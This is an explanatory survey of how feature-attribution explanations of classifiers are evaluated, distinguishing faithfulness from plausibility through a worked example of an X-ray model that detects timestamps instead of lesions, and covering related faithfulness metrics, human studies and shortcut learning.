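# Faithfulness and Plausibility of Explanations When a Classifier's True Decision Rule Is Known

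## The labelling rule, the model's rule and the explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a trained model produced a given output. Much of it deals with classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a chest scan or a row of a table, and return one label from a fixed set, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The separate pieces of information in the input are its features. These are the columns in a table, while in an image they may be single pixels or larger things a person would recognise, such as a dark spot in a lung.

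To create this function, developers collect examples with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the finished classifier labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on examples that the developers held back from training. Neither figure shows which features led to the correct answers. A large neural network has millions of internal numbers that mean little to a reader, so researchers have built methods that explain a finished classifier's output for a single input. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to the prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap.

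It is hard to check whether a heatmap is right because, on ordinary data, nobody has a correct one to compare it with. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes this as the lack of an oracle. A popular workaround is to write a labelling rule, build a dataset whose labels follow it, train a classifier on that dataset, and count an explanation as good when it highlights the features in the rule. But an explanation is supposed to describe the model, which may not have learned the rule that produced the labels.

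### What attribution methods compute

Four attribution methods are common in this literature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) defines gradient saliency for image networks as the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that the score is highly sensitive to small changes in that pixel.

The derivative only describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can hide a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that, so at $x=2$ the derivative is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ such as a black image and accumulates the gradient of the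 model's output $F$ along the straight line to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. In the one-feature example, a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME switches off random parts of the input (words in a text, patches in an image), runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each feature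 with the change in the expected output when its value is revealed. Because this change can depend on the order in which features are revealed, SHAP averages over all orders.

All four are well-defined calculations on a trained model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that the further step of calling the results "importance" is the one that needs justification. A correctly computed gradient can still give a reader a false idea of what the model relied on.

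### Two rules and a claim about one of them

The phrase "the true rule" can blur three different things. The labelling rule is the rule that assigned the correct labels to the data. The features it depends on are the true cause of the label, and any other feature is unrelated, even if it happens to correlate with the label. The model's rule is the function that the trained classifier computes from its input, whatever produced the labels. The explanation is a claim about the model's rule, and the claim can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, including how well it matches the cause they expect. (Both notions have formal measures, which need a discussion of their own.)

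"Ground truth" has the same ambiguity. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two kinds of ground-truth explanation. One consists of the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The other consists of the features that influence the model's prediction, including any accidental correlation the model has picked up. The paper bases its tests on the model's behaviour, since that is what an explanation method is meant to describe. A reference answer from the labelling rule can replace one from the model's rule only if the model has learned the labelling rule.

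The designer of a dataset knows the labelling rule because they wrote it. The model is trained only on the labelled examples, and the training procedure accepts any function that fits them, which may not be the labelling rule. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) describes an ideal in which the learned function converges on the phenomenon behind the labels as the number of examples grows, so that explanations of the function also explain the phenomenon. This can happen only if the candidate rules give different labels on some of the examples, and sometimes they agree on every example, however many there are.

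In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez built a toy dataset whose labels fit two rules. Each image is five pixels by five, in four colours. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differ in colour. In class 2 neither condition holds. A classifier could therefore label every image correctly by checking the corners, the top middle or some mixture of the two. Their small neural network consistently learned the corner rule when they restarted training from new random values. Knowing exactly how the labels related to the pixels did not tell the designers which rule the network would adopt.

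The evidence is partly circular, because Ross and colleagues identified the corner rule with LIME and input gradients, which are themselves explanation methods. Their follow-up is more persuasive. When they penalised sensitivity to the corner pixels during training, the network switched to the top-middle rule, and when they penalised both regions, it did no better than guessing.

Ambiguity this neat is unusual, but trained networks also depart from the designer's rule in less contrived data. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) examines a synthetic benchmark made of separate clusters of points, whose designers specified which features matter in each cluster. They gave the horizontal feature no importance in one cluster. Yet the trained network's nearest decision boundary, the line where its predicted class changes, separated the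 points by that feature. An attribution method that reported the horizontal feature as important there would have described the network correctly but received a lower score.

Researchers can make a similar mistake even when they deliberately try to control what the model uses. In an earlier test described by Zhou and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that perfectly predicted the class. Their model scored well on backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as the only correct answer for an explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it also scored well on the animals alone. A high score on backgrounds alone therefore did not show that the model used only the background.

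The obvious precaution is to check whether the model learned the rule before grading its explanations. *AIDE* (2024), which proposes a method that explains predictions through examples, plants rules such as "all French messages are spam" in its training data. Before scoring any explanation against a rule, it measures the model's accuracy on the messages that the rule covers. This check catches a model that missed the rule, but it is less reliable at detecting one that gives the same answers by using some other feature that accompanies French text.

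### The lesion and the timestamp

Zhou and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical case that illustrates the distinction. A developer trains a network to detect cancer in X-rays from two sources, a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre sees far more cancer and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network may learn to detect the timestamp.

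A simplified version uses three binary variables. Let $C = 1$ if a scan contains a lesion, $S = 1$ if it carries a timestamp, and $Y = 1$ if its correct label is "cancer". The labelling rule is $Y = C$, so the lesion alone determines the correct label. In the training scans, however, $S$ agrees with $Y$ 95% of the time. Suppose one classifier, the lesion model, returns $C$ and another, the timestamp model, returns $S$. They give different answers on only 5% of these scans, so ordinary accuracy figures distinguish them only weakly.

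Anyone who suspects the timestamp can tell the two models apart by an intervention, a deliberate change to the input made to see what happens to the output. If the timestamp is erased from a scan that has both a lesion and a timestamp, the lesion model still returns "cancer", but the timestamp model changes to "no cancer". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the size of such a change as the true importance of a component. By that measure, the timestamp has importance 1 and the lesion 0 for the timestamp model. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost any real dataset, nobody can anticipate every artefact worth erasing. This is why people turn to attribution methods.

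Suppose an attribution method then highlights one of the two features on that scan. There are four possible cases.

| Model uses | Explanation highlights | Faithful? | Matches the labelling rule? | What a viewer would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Lesion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Lesion | Timestamp | No | No | The model relies on the timestamp and needs replacing |
| Timestamp | Lesion | No | Yes | The model detects the lesion and is safe to use |
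| Timestamp | Timestamp | Yes | No | The attribution method has failed, if the viewer assumes that the model learned the labelling rule |

Someone looking at the heatmap sees only the second column. A highlighted lesion fits both the first and third rows, and a highlighted timestamp fits both the second and fourth. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues make the latter point in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), where they explain that when an explanation looks wrong, either the method has failed or it has correctly exposed a flaw in the model or the data, and a single visual inspection cannot show which. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from axioms in 2017 because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the model's errors from the attribution method's.

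An explanation that looks wrong at least gives people a reason to investigate, but nothing looks wrong in the third row. The heatmap shows what a radiologist would hope to see, its score against the labelling rule is perfect, and the hospital deploys a model that detects timestamps. Mucsányi and colleagues call it confirmation bias to judge an explanation by what people think the attribution should be, without checking what the model based its prediction on. For Zhou and colleagues, agreement with human judgement supports plausibility but not faithfulness.

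On real chest X-rays, networks with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in this kind of agreement. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) made two variants of a network that recognises lung conditions. They trained one further to produce heatmaps inside the regions radiologists had outlined, and the other to produce heatmaps outside them, using the attribution method Grad-CAM to generate the heatmaps. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the area under the curve (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.84 for the original network, 0.84 for the first variant and 0.83 for the second. Their hit rates, which measure agreement between heatmap and outline, were 0.11, 0.58 and 0.03 respectively.

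The attribution method was the same throughout, so a benchmark that treated those hit rates as scores for Grad-CAM would be wrong. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks mainly measure the model. This may be slightly too strong for their own experiment, because the extra training acted on the heatmaps directly. It could have changed which parts of the image the network uses, or it could have moved the heatmaps while the network went on using much the same parts. The hit rates therefore measure the combination of model and method.

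The table also simplifies how attribution methods assign credit, which they usually divide between features. How SHAP divides it depends on the choice of value function, which gives the output to expect from the model when only some features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that SHAP's axioms determine a single set of scores only after this function is fixed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two candidates in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The observational version keeps the relationship between known and unknown features found in the data, while the interventional version breaks it.

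The difference is easy to compute for the timestamp model. Assume that half of all scans contain a lesion and that the timestamp errs equally often in both directions, and explain a scan with $C = S = 1$. With nothing known, the expected output is 0.5. In the observational version, learning that there is a lesion raises it to 0.95, because a lesion makes a timestamp likely, and learning that there is a timestamp raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

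$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.95 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\right] = 0.225, \qquad \phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.95)\right] = 0.275.$$

So the lesion gets 45% of the credit for the output of a model that does not use it. In the interventional version, fixing the lesion's value leaves the expected output at 0.5, and the scores are 0 for the lesion and 0.5 for the timestamp.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in US health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and left out body mass index. Observational SHAP still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it correlates with features the model used, while interventional SHAP attributed none of the prediction to it.

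They still see a use for observational scores. In another experiment they generated labels from 40 causal genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores. A biologist looking for causal genes wants the labelling rule and uses the model only to find it. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier detects lesions needs interventional scores, because the observational score of 0.225 would look like partial evidence that it does.

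## What faithfulness and plausibility mean and how each is measured

Much of the literature takes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which describes faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that researchers attach to a finished classifier and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce plausible explanations, ones that sound like human reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did, so there is no guarantee they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most that someone like a judge, on seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, will mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real grounds.

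They want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement of the explanation, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out human gold labels, which are reference answers such as the words annotators marked as the reason for a label. Gold labels show what the model should have used, but models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake has to give the bad reason behind it.

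An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although every heatmap would be unfaithful.

A test can still involve people if their answers are scored against the model's output. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation, predicts the model's output, and scores a point if the prediction is correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly measures how much a language model's explanations of its own behaviour help an observer predict that behaviour.

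### Why a match with the labelling rule measures plausibility

A labelling rule written by a dataset's designer is more exact than an annotator's opinion, so it might seem exempt from the objection to gold labels. A guide to explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, takes this view. If the process that generated the data fixes a unique reason for each label, the guide counts agreement between an explanation and that reason as fidelity, another word for faithfulness. It counts agreement with human annotations as plausibility.

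The guide acknowledges that this assumes a model with accurate predictions uses the intended reason. That assumption can fail when the data fit more than one rule, as Ross and colleagues' five-by-five images did. Until a separate test shows that the model follows the labelling rule, a match between the explanation and that rule shows only plausibility, meaning that the explanation names what an informed person would expect. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point about explanations in words.

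DFKI also passes on a recommendation to score only the examples that the model labels correctly and with confidence. This removes cases in which the model plainly failed to apply the rule. But it would keep nearly all of the timestamp model's scans, so the separate test has to be an intervention, such as erasing the lesion. If the model passes, the labelling rule becomes a fair reference for its behaviour on inputs like those tested. (The match may still be incomplete, because a model can also use a suppressor variable, a feature with no association with the label that cancels noise in another feature.)

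### Three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test for properties they think a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions. They don't endorse the assumptions, and each one has simple counterexamples.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their outputs are identical. This test can reject a method that is accurate. For example, one program might decide whether a whole number is even by looking at the last digit, while another divides the number by two and checks the remainder. Accurate explanations of the two programs would differ even though their outputs are always the same. Trained networks can differ in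 the same way.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Researchers who rely on it change an input slightly and expect the explanation to stay much the same if the output does. The assumption would fail for a loan model that checks income for applicants under 40 and savings for everyone else. Two almost identical applicants aged 39 and 40, both with high incomes and large savings, would both get the loan, the first because of income and the second because of savings.

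The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heatmaps depend on this assumption because they give each feature a single number. The assumption fails for a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Switching on the first input raises the output if the second is off and lowers it if the second is on, so no single score describes its effect.

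Because the assumptions fail so easily, a critic can find a counterexample to almost any explanation method. Many papers did this, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought it unproductive. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and so must be wrong somewhere. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, which could vary across models, tasks, or regions of the input space. A method might then be good enough for one network on one kind of scan without being faithful everywhere. They left the formal measures to others.

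### Scoring plausibility

Plausibility is easier to score. Annotators outline the part of an image that justifies its label, and a program compares the outline with the highlighted pixels. Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and a heatmap highlights 150, of which 60 are on the lesion, the intersection over union is 60/190, or about 0.32. The heatmap still passes the pointing game if its highest-scoring pixel is one of those 60.

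Researchers can also measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the surgeons made a first judgement, saw the model's answer with a heatmap, rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement, and then made a final decision. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not, and the gap remained after Jin and colleagues allowed for how easy each scan was. They conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the model's answer. The influence could partly run the other way, since a surgeon who already agrees with the model will probably rate its heatmap higher.

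### Scoring faithfulness by changing the input

Most measures of faithfulness change the input and compare the model's response with what the explanation implies, rather than relying on opinion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents three of these measures in a common notation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the class it predicts on input $x$. That class stays fixed when the input changes.

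Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), applies to a list of attribution scores $\phi$. It draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, from DeYoung and colleagues (2020), apply to a rationale $R$, a set of features that the explanation names as important. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with them deleted. Then

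$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Good scores are low for sufficiency, which means the named features can support the prediction on their own, and high for comprehensiveness, which means removing those features weakens the prediction.

These can give opposite verdicts on a very small model. Let the model return the OR of two inputs, $s(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and explain its output when both are 1, with deletion setting an input to 0. For a rationale that names only $x_1$,

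$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(1,1) - s(1,0) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{COMP} = s(1,1) - s(0,1) = 0.$$

A score of zero is perfect for sufficiency but the worst possible here for comprehensiveness. The explanation is faithful if it is taken to mean that $x_1$ is enough for the output, but not if it is taken to mean that the output needs $x_1$.

A rationale that names both inputs gets a perfect score on both measures, but it doesn't show that either input alone would be enough. The same rationale also gets perfect scores for a model that returns the AND of the inputs, even though that model needs both.

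Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. If each perturbation switches off only one input of the OR model, the output never changes, and the best explanation gives both inputs a score of zero. If the perturbations switch off $x_1$, $x_2$ or both with equal probability, the lowest possible infidelity is 1/9, reached by giving each input a score of 1/3. SHAP gives each input 1/2, which has an infidelity of 1/6.

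Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur without two interchangeable inputs. They construct a score over four binary features that never falls when a feature is switched on. They then compare three attribution lists for the input with all four features on, taking the two highest-scoring features in each list as its rationale.

| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
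|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. The top row gives the exact effect of deleting any single feature, and deleting feature 1 lowers the score by far the most, from 20 to 8. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, because most of feature 1's contribution comes from its combination with features 3 and 4.

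### Inputs the model never saw

All of these measures run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If someone covers a lesion with a black square and the cancer score drops, the model may have relied on the lesion, or the black square itself may have lowered the score. The same problem arises in the OR example if the two inputs always agreed in training. The measures depend on the model's outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), which the training data did not constrain. The model could have learned OR, AND or either input alone with the same training accuracy.

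A model's decision rule covers every possible input, including strange ones, but a hospital wants to know what the model relies on in the scans it will actually be used on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reflects this concern in its definition of faithfulness. Attribution scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on, or regularised for, the altered inputs that those interventions produce.

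This helps people who train their own model, but it isn't an option for explaining a finished one. A procedure called ROAR deletes the supposedly important features from the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. The altered inputs then match the new model's training data, but the new model may rely on different features from the original. Synthetic datasets are a cleaner solution because their designers can generate a natural-looking input without the feature in question.

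### Choosing between measures

To explain why careful measures of faithfulness disagree, Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that researchers share a general requirement that leaves important details open. They also consider whether researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of features does not specify what it claims about the model. People can read it as claiming that the output depends on those features or that the features are enough to produce it.

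To locate the open choices, they rewrite eight existing measures in one form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ determines what counts as a favourable response from the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each make a single comparison, but they differ in which features they remove and in whether a fall in the score counts for or against the explanation. On this account, resolving the disagreement requires justifying a choice rather than measuring more precisely. Shanklin and colleagues think the justification can come from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

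The test case is the notice that a US lender must send to an applicant it turns down, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with a version of SHAP that takes the difference in risk score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant and divides it among the applicant's features. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice.

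Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the rejected applicant fell short and should help them qualify. They find no such grounds for deciding how to treat joint effects. Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve also has a flaw. As in the OR problem, if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. Their account therefore narrows the choice of measure in a given setting but doesn't always settle it.

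It also covers only measures that use a fixed model's scores. Two models with the same outputs on every input will get the same results on all eight measures, even if they work differently inside. Testing whether an explanation reflects the model's "reasoning process" in the literal sense therefore requires another kind of evidence.

### Can people tell which explanations are faithful?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a skill that this would require, which is identifying which earlier sentence in a model's written reasoning influenced a later one. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving school maths problems. For each target sentence, they deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the target again. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the target's meaning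 changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced the target. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. When at least half of them chose the same answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

In one sample question, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might pick the earlier sentence that states the distance. Deleting that sentence changes nothing, perhaps because the maths problem also states the distance. Like comprehensiveness, the test can therefore miss information that a model uses, because deleting one of two copies of a fact may have no effect. Some of the "wrong" answers may have named sentences that the model did use. The study also concerns written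 reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about heatmaps.

A study of heatmaps suggests that expertise can lead people to judge an explanation by its plausibility and overlook its faithfulness. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) presented 22 computer science students and 22 doctors with made-up explanations of image classifiers, each with a faithfulness score. Participants who could do the classification task themselves tended to recommend models whose heatmaps matched their knowledge, whatever the faithfulness score. Those who lacked the knowledge relied more on the score, though not all of their results were statistically significant.

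Studies like these need to judge faithfulness against a reference taken from the model. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of hate-speech classifications and found almost no correlation between their faithfulness ratings and "ground-truth faithfulness". But that ground truth consisted of words that human annotators had marked, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, Aziz was comparing the ratings with plausibility.

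### Plausibility as a goal

Plausibility still has value, and many researchers pursue it deliberately. Jin and colleagues cite a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. They list the usual reasons for pursuing it. People follow an explanation more easily when it uses features they already associate with the label, and they judge one another's explanations by their plausibility. Plausible explanations may make a system more transparent and easier to trust. They may also indicate that the model has learned sensible features and that its prediction is correct. If so, a radiologist who sees a heatmap centred on a rib has a good reason to overrule the model.

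Jin and colleagues still reject plausibility as a criterion. To show that an implausible explanation can aid understanding, they imagine a classifier that tells bees from flies by the flower in the picture. A heatmap on the flower, with a caption naming it, is an implausible reason for "bee" but makes the model's mistake clear. On transparency, they argue that once the explanation is fixed, its plausibility depends only on human expectations and its faithfulness only on the model, so neither is informative about the other. This goes a little too far, because training on human labels can link the model to human expectations. Without evidence of such a link, though, plausibility is a poor substitute for testing the model.

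Their argument about trust is the most practical. Suppose a user either accepts the model's answer or relies on their own, and accepts with probability $q$ whether or not the model is right. If the model's accuracy is $a_M$ and the user's is $a_H$, the accuracy of the pair is

$$q\,a_M + (1-q)\,a_H,$$

which cannot exceed the better of the two. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and $q = 0.7$, it is 0.87. Now suppose that explanations look convincing mainly when the model is right, so that the user accepts 95% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the two make their errors independently, their joint accuracy rises to about 0.95. Plausibility is useful here because it tracks correctness, and Jin and colleagues' earlier work on two medical imaging tasks found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

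Researchers compared 16 attribution methods on brain scans and found that the methods with higher average plausibility also produced more plausible explanations of wrong predictions. That is almost bound to happen if a method makes all its heatmaps look more plausible. The researchers would keep plausibility as an intermediate measure, valuable to the extent that it helps people catch errors or biases.

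They do concede that training a model to give plausible explanations may teach it to use better features. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs with an added cue, such as a coloured corner square, that usually predicted the label. Training that pushed the attributions onto the clothing raised the share falling there by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the cue no longer predicted the label, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on pictures with everything except the clothing removed improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average.

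In one setting, Dembinsky and colleagues combined these kinds of training, using a corner square that matched the label 95% of the time. The network came to rely more on the clothing and less on the square, and its heatmaps also moved to the clothing. But the heatmaps scored worse than before on a perturbation test of faithfulness. The researchers think the training changed the heatmaps more than it changed the network, which was still partly sensitive to the square.

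## How an accurate model can rely on unrelated features

The timestamp model from the X-ray example is correct exactly when the timestamp matches the true label, so its accuracy on any set of scans equals how often the two match. They matched in 95% of the training scans, so the model will score about 95% on test scans from the same collection, while the lesion model will score 100%. A tester who suspects that the model relies on the timestamp can widen this gap by editing the test scans, either flipping a coin to decide whether each scan carries a timestamp or stamping only the scans without cancer.

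| Model returns "cancer" if it finds | Ordinary test scans | Timestamps randomised | Timestamps always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A timestamp | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Either one | 97.5% | 75% | 50% |

The model in the bottom row misclassifies only healthy scans with a timestamp. Half of all scans are healthy, so its accuracy is $(1+a)/2$ when the agreement rate is $a$.

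When the timestamp and the lesion agree on 95% of scans, a tester could tell the two models apart without editing any scans. The timestamp is wrong on about 50 of 1,000 ordinary test scans, and on those the lesion model scores 100% and the timestamp model 0%. But the tester would have to suspect the timestamp already to pick out those 50 scans. The timestamp model's overall score of 95% gives little reason for suspicion, because a lesion model that misread one scan in twenty would score the same.

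If the timestamp always agrees with the label, in both training and testing, there are no such scans. All three models then score 100% on the whole test set and on every part of it, and collecting more scans from the same two hospitals doesn't help. In Ross and colleagues' five-by-five images, the corner rule and the top-middle rule also always agreed with each other.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

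*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its example, a standard three-layer network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use at least three rules: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It labelled new pictures of the same kind easily but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location. People would expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

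A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a related idea. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy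 on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Pixelation shows that the networks differ but not which features they use. The researchers' experiment with the language model BERT comes closer to identifying the features. They trained 100 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to, again varying only the random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then tested the versions on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession or to someone else. The wording made the answer clear, but a model could also guess from the pronoun's gender and the profession. The effect of gender on a version's answers correlated with the real share of women in each profession, and this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions.

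Many genetic variants occur together, so a model that predicts a trait can use one variant from each correlated group and leave out the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two populations was only 0.135.

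Researchers call a collection of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should help people choose between such models. A single reference answer for each input works against this, because it rewards an explanation method for giving the same explanation for every model in the set. A method that always highlighted the lesion would receive a perfect score for both the lesion model and the timestamp model.

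Even when the reference answer comes from the model, a score can miss how much the model relies on each feature. Rawal and colleagues consider two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on its two features and the other with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Several common scores compare only the signs and ranking of the features, so they rate any explanation the same for both models, although the first model relies relatively more on its higher-weighted feature.

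### Why training can favour the unrelated feature

Sometimes the unrelated feature predicts the training labels better than any other feature the network can extract. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photographs didn't show, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs would have to use the ink. In deployment, though, the classifier would have to help with diagnosis before any doctor had marked the skin.

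The same can happen with X-rays if lesions are faint. Suppose a network can read the lesion correctly on only 90% of scans, while the timestamp agrees with the label on 95%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The timestamp is right and the lesion reading wrong on $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of scans, and the reverse is true on $0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5\%$. The network is therefore most accurate if it always follows the timestamp. The lesion reading can affect the network's confidence, but it should never change the answer.

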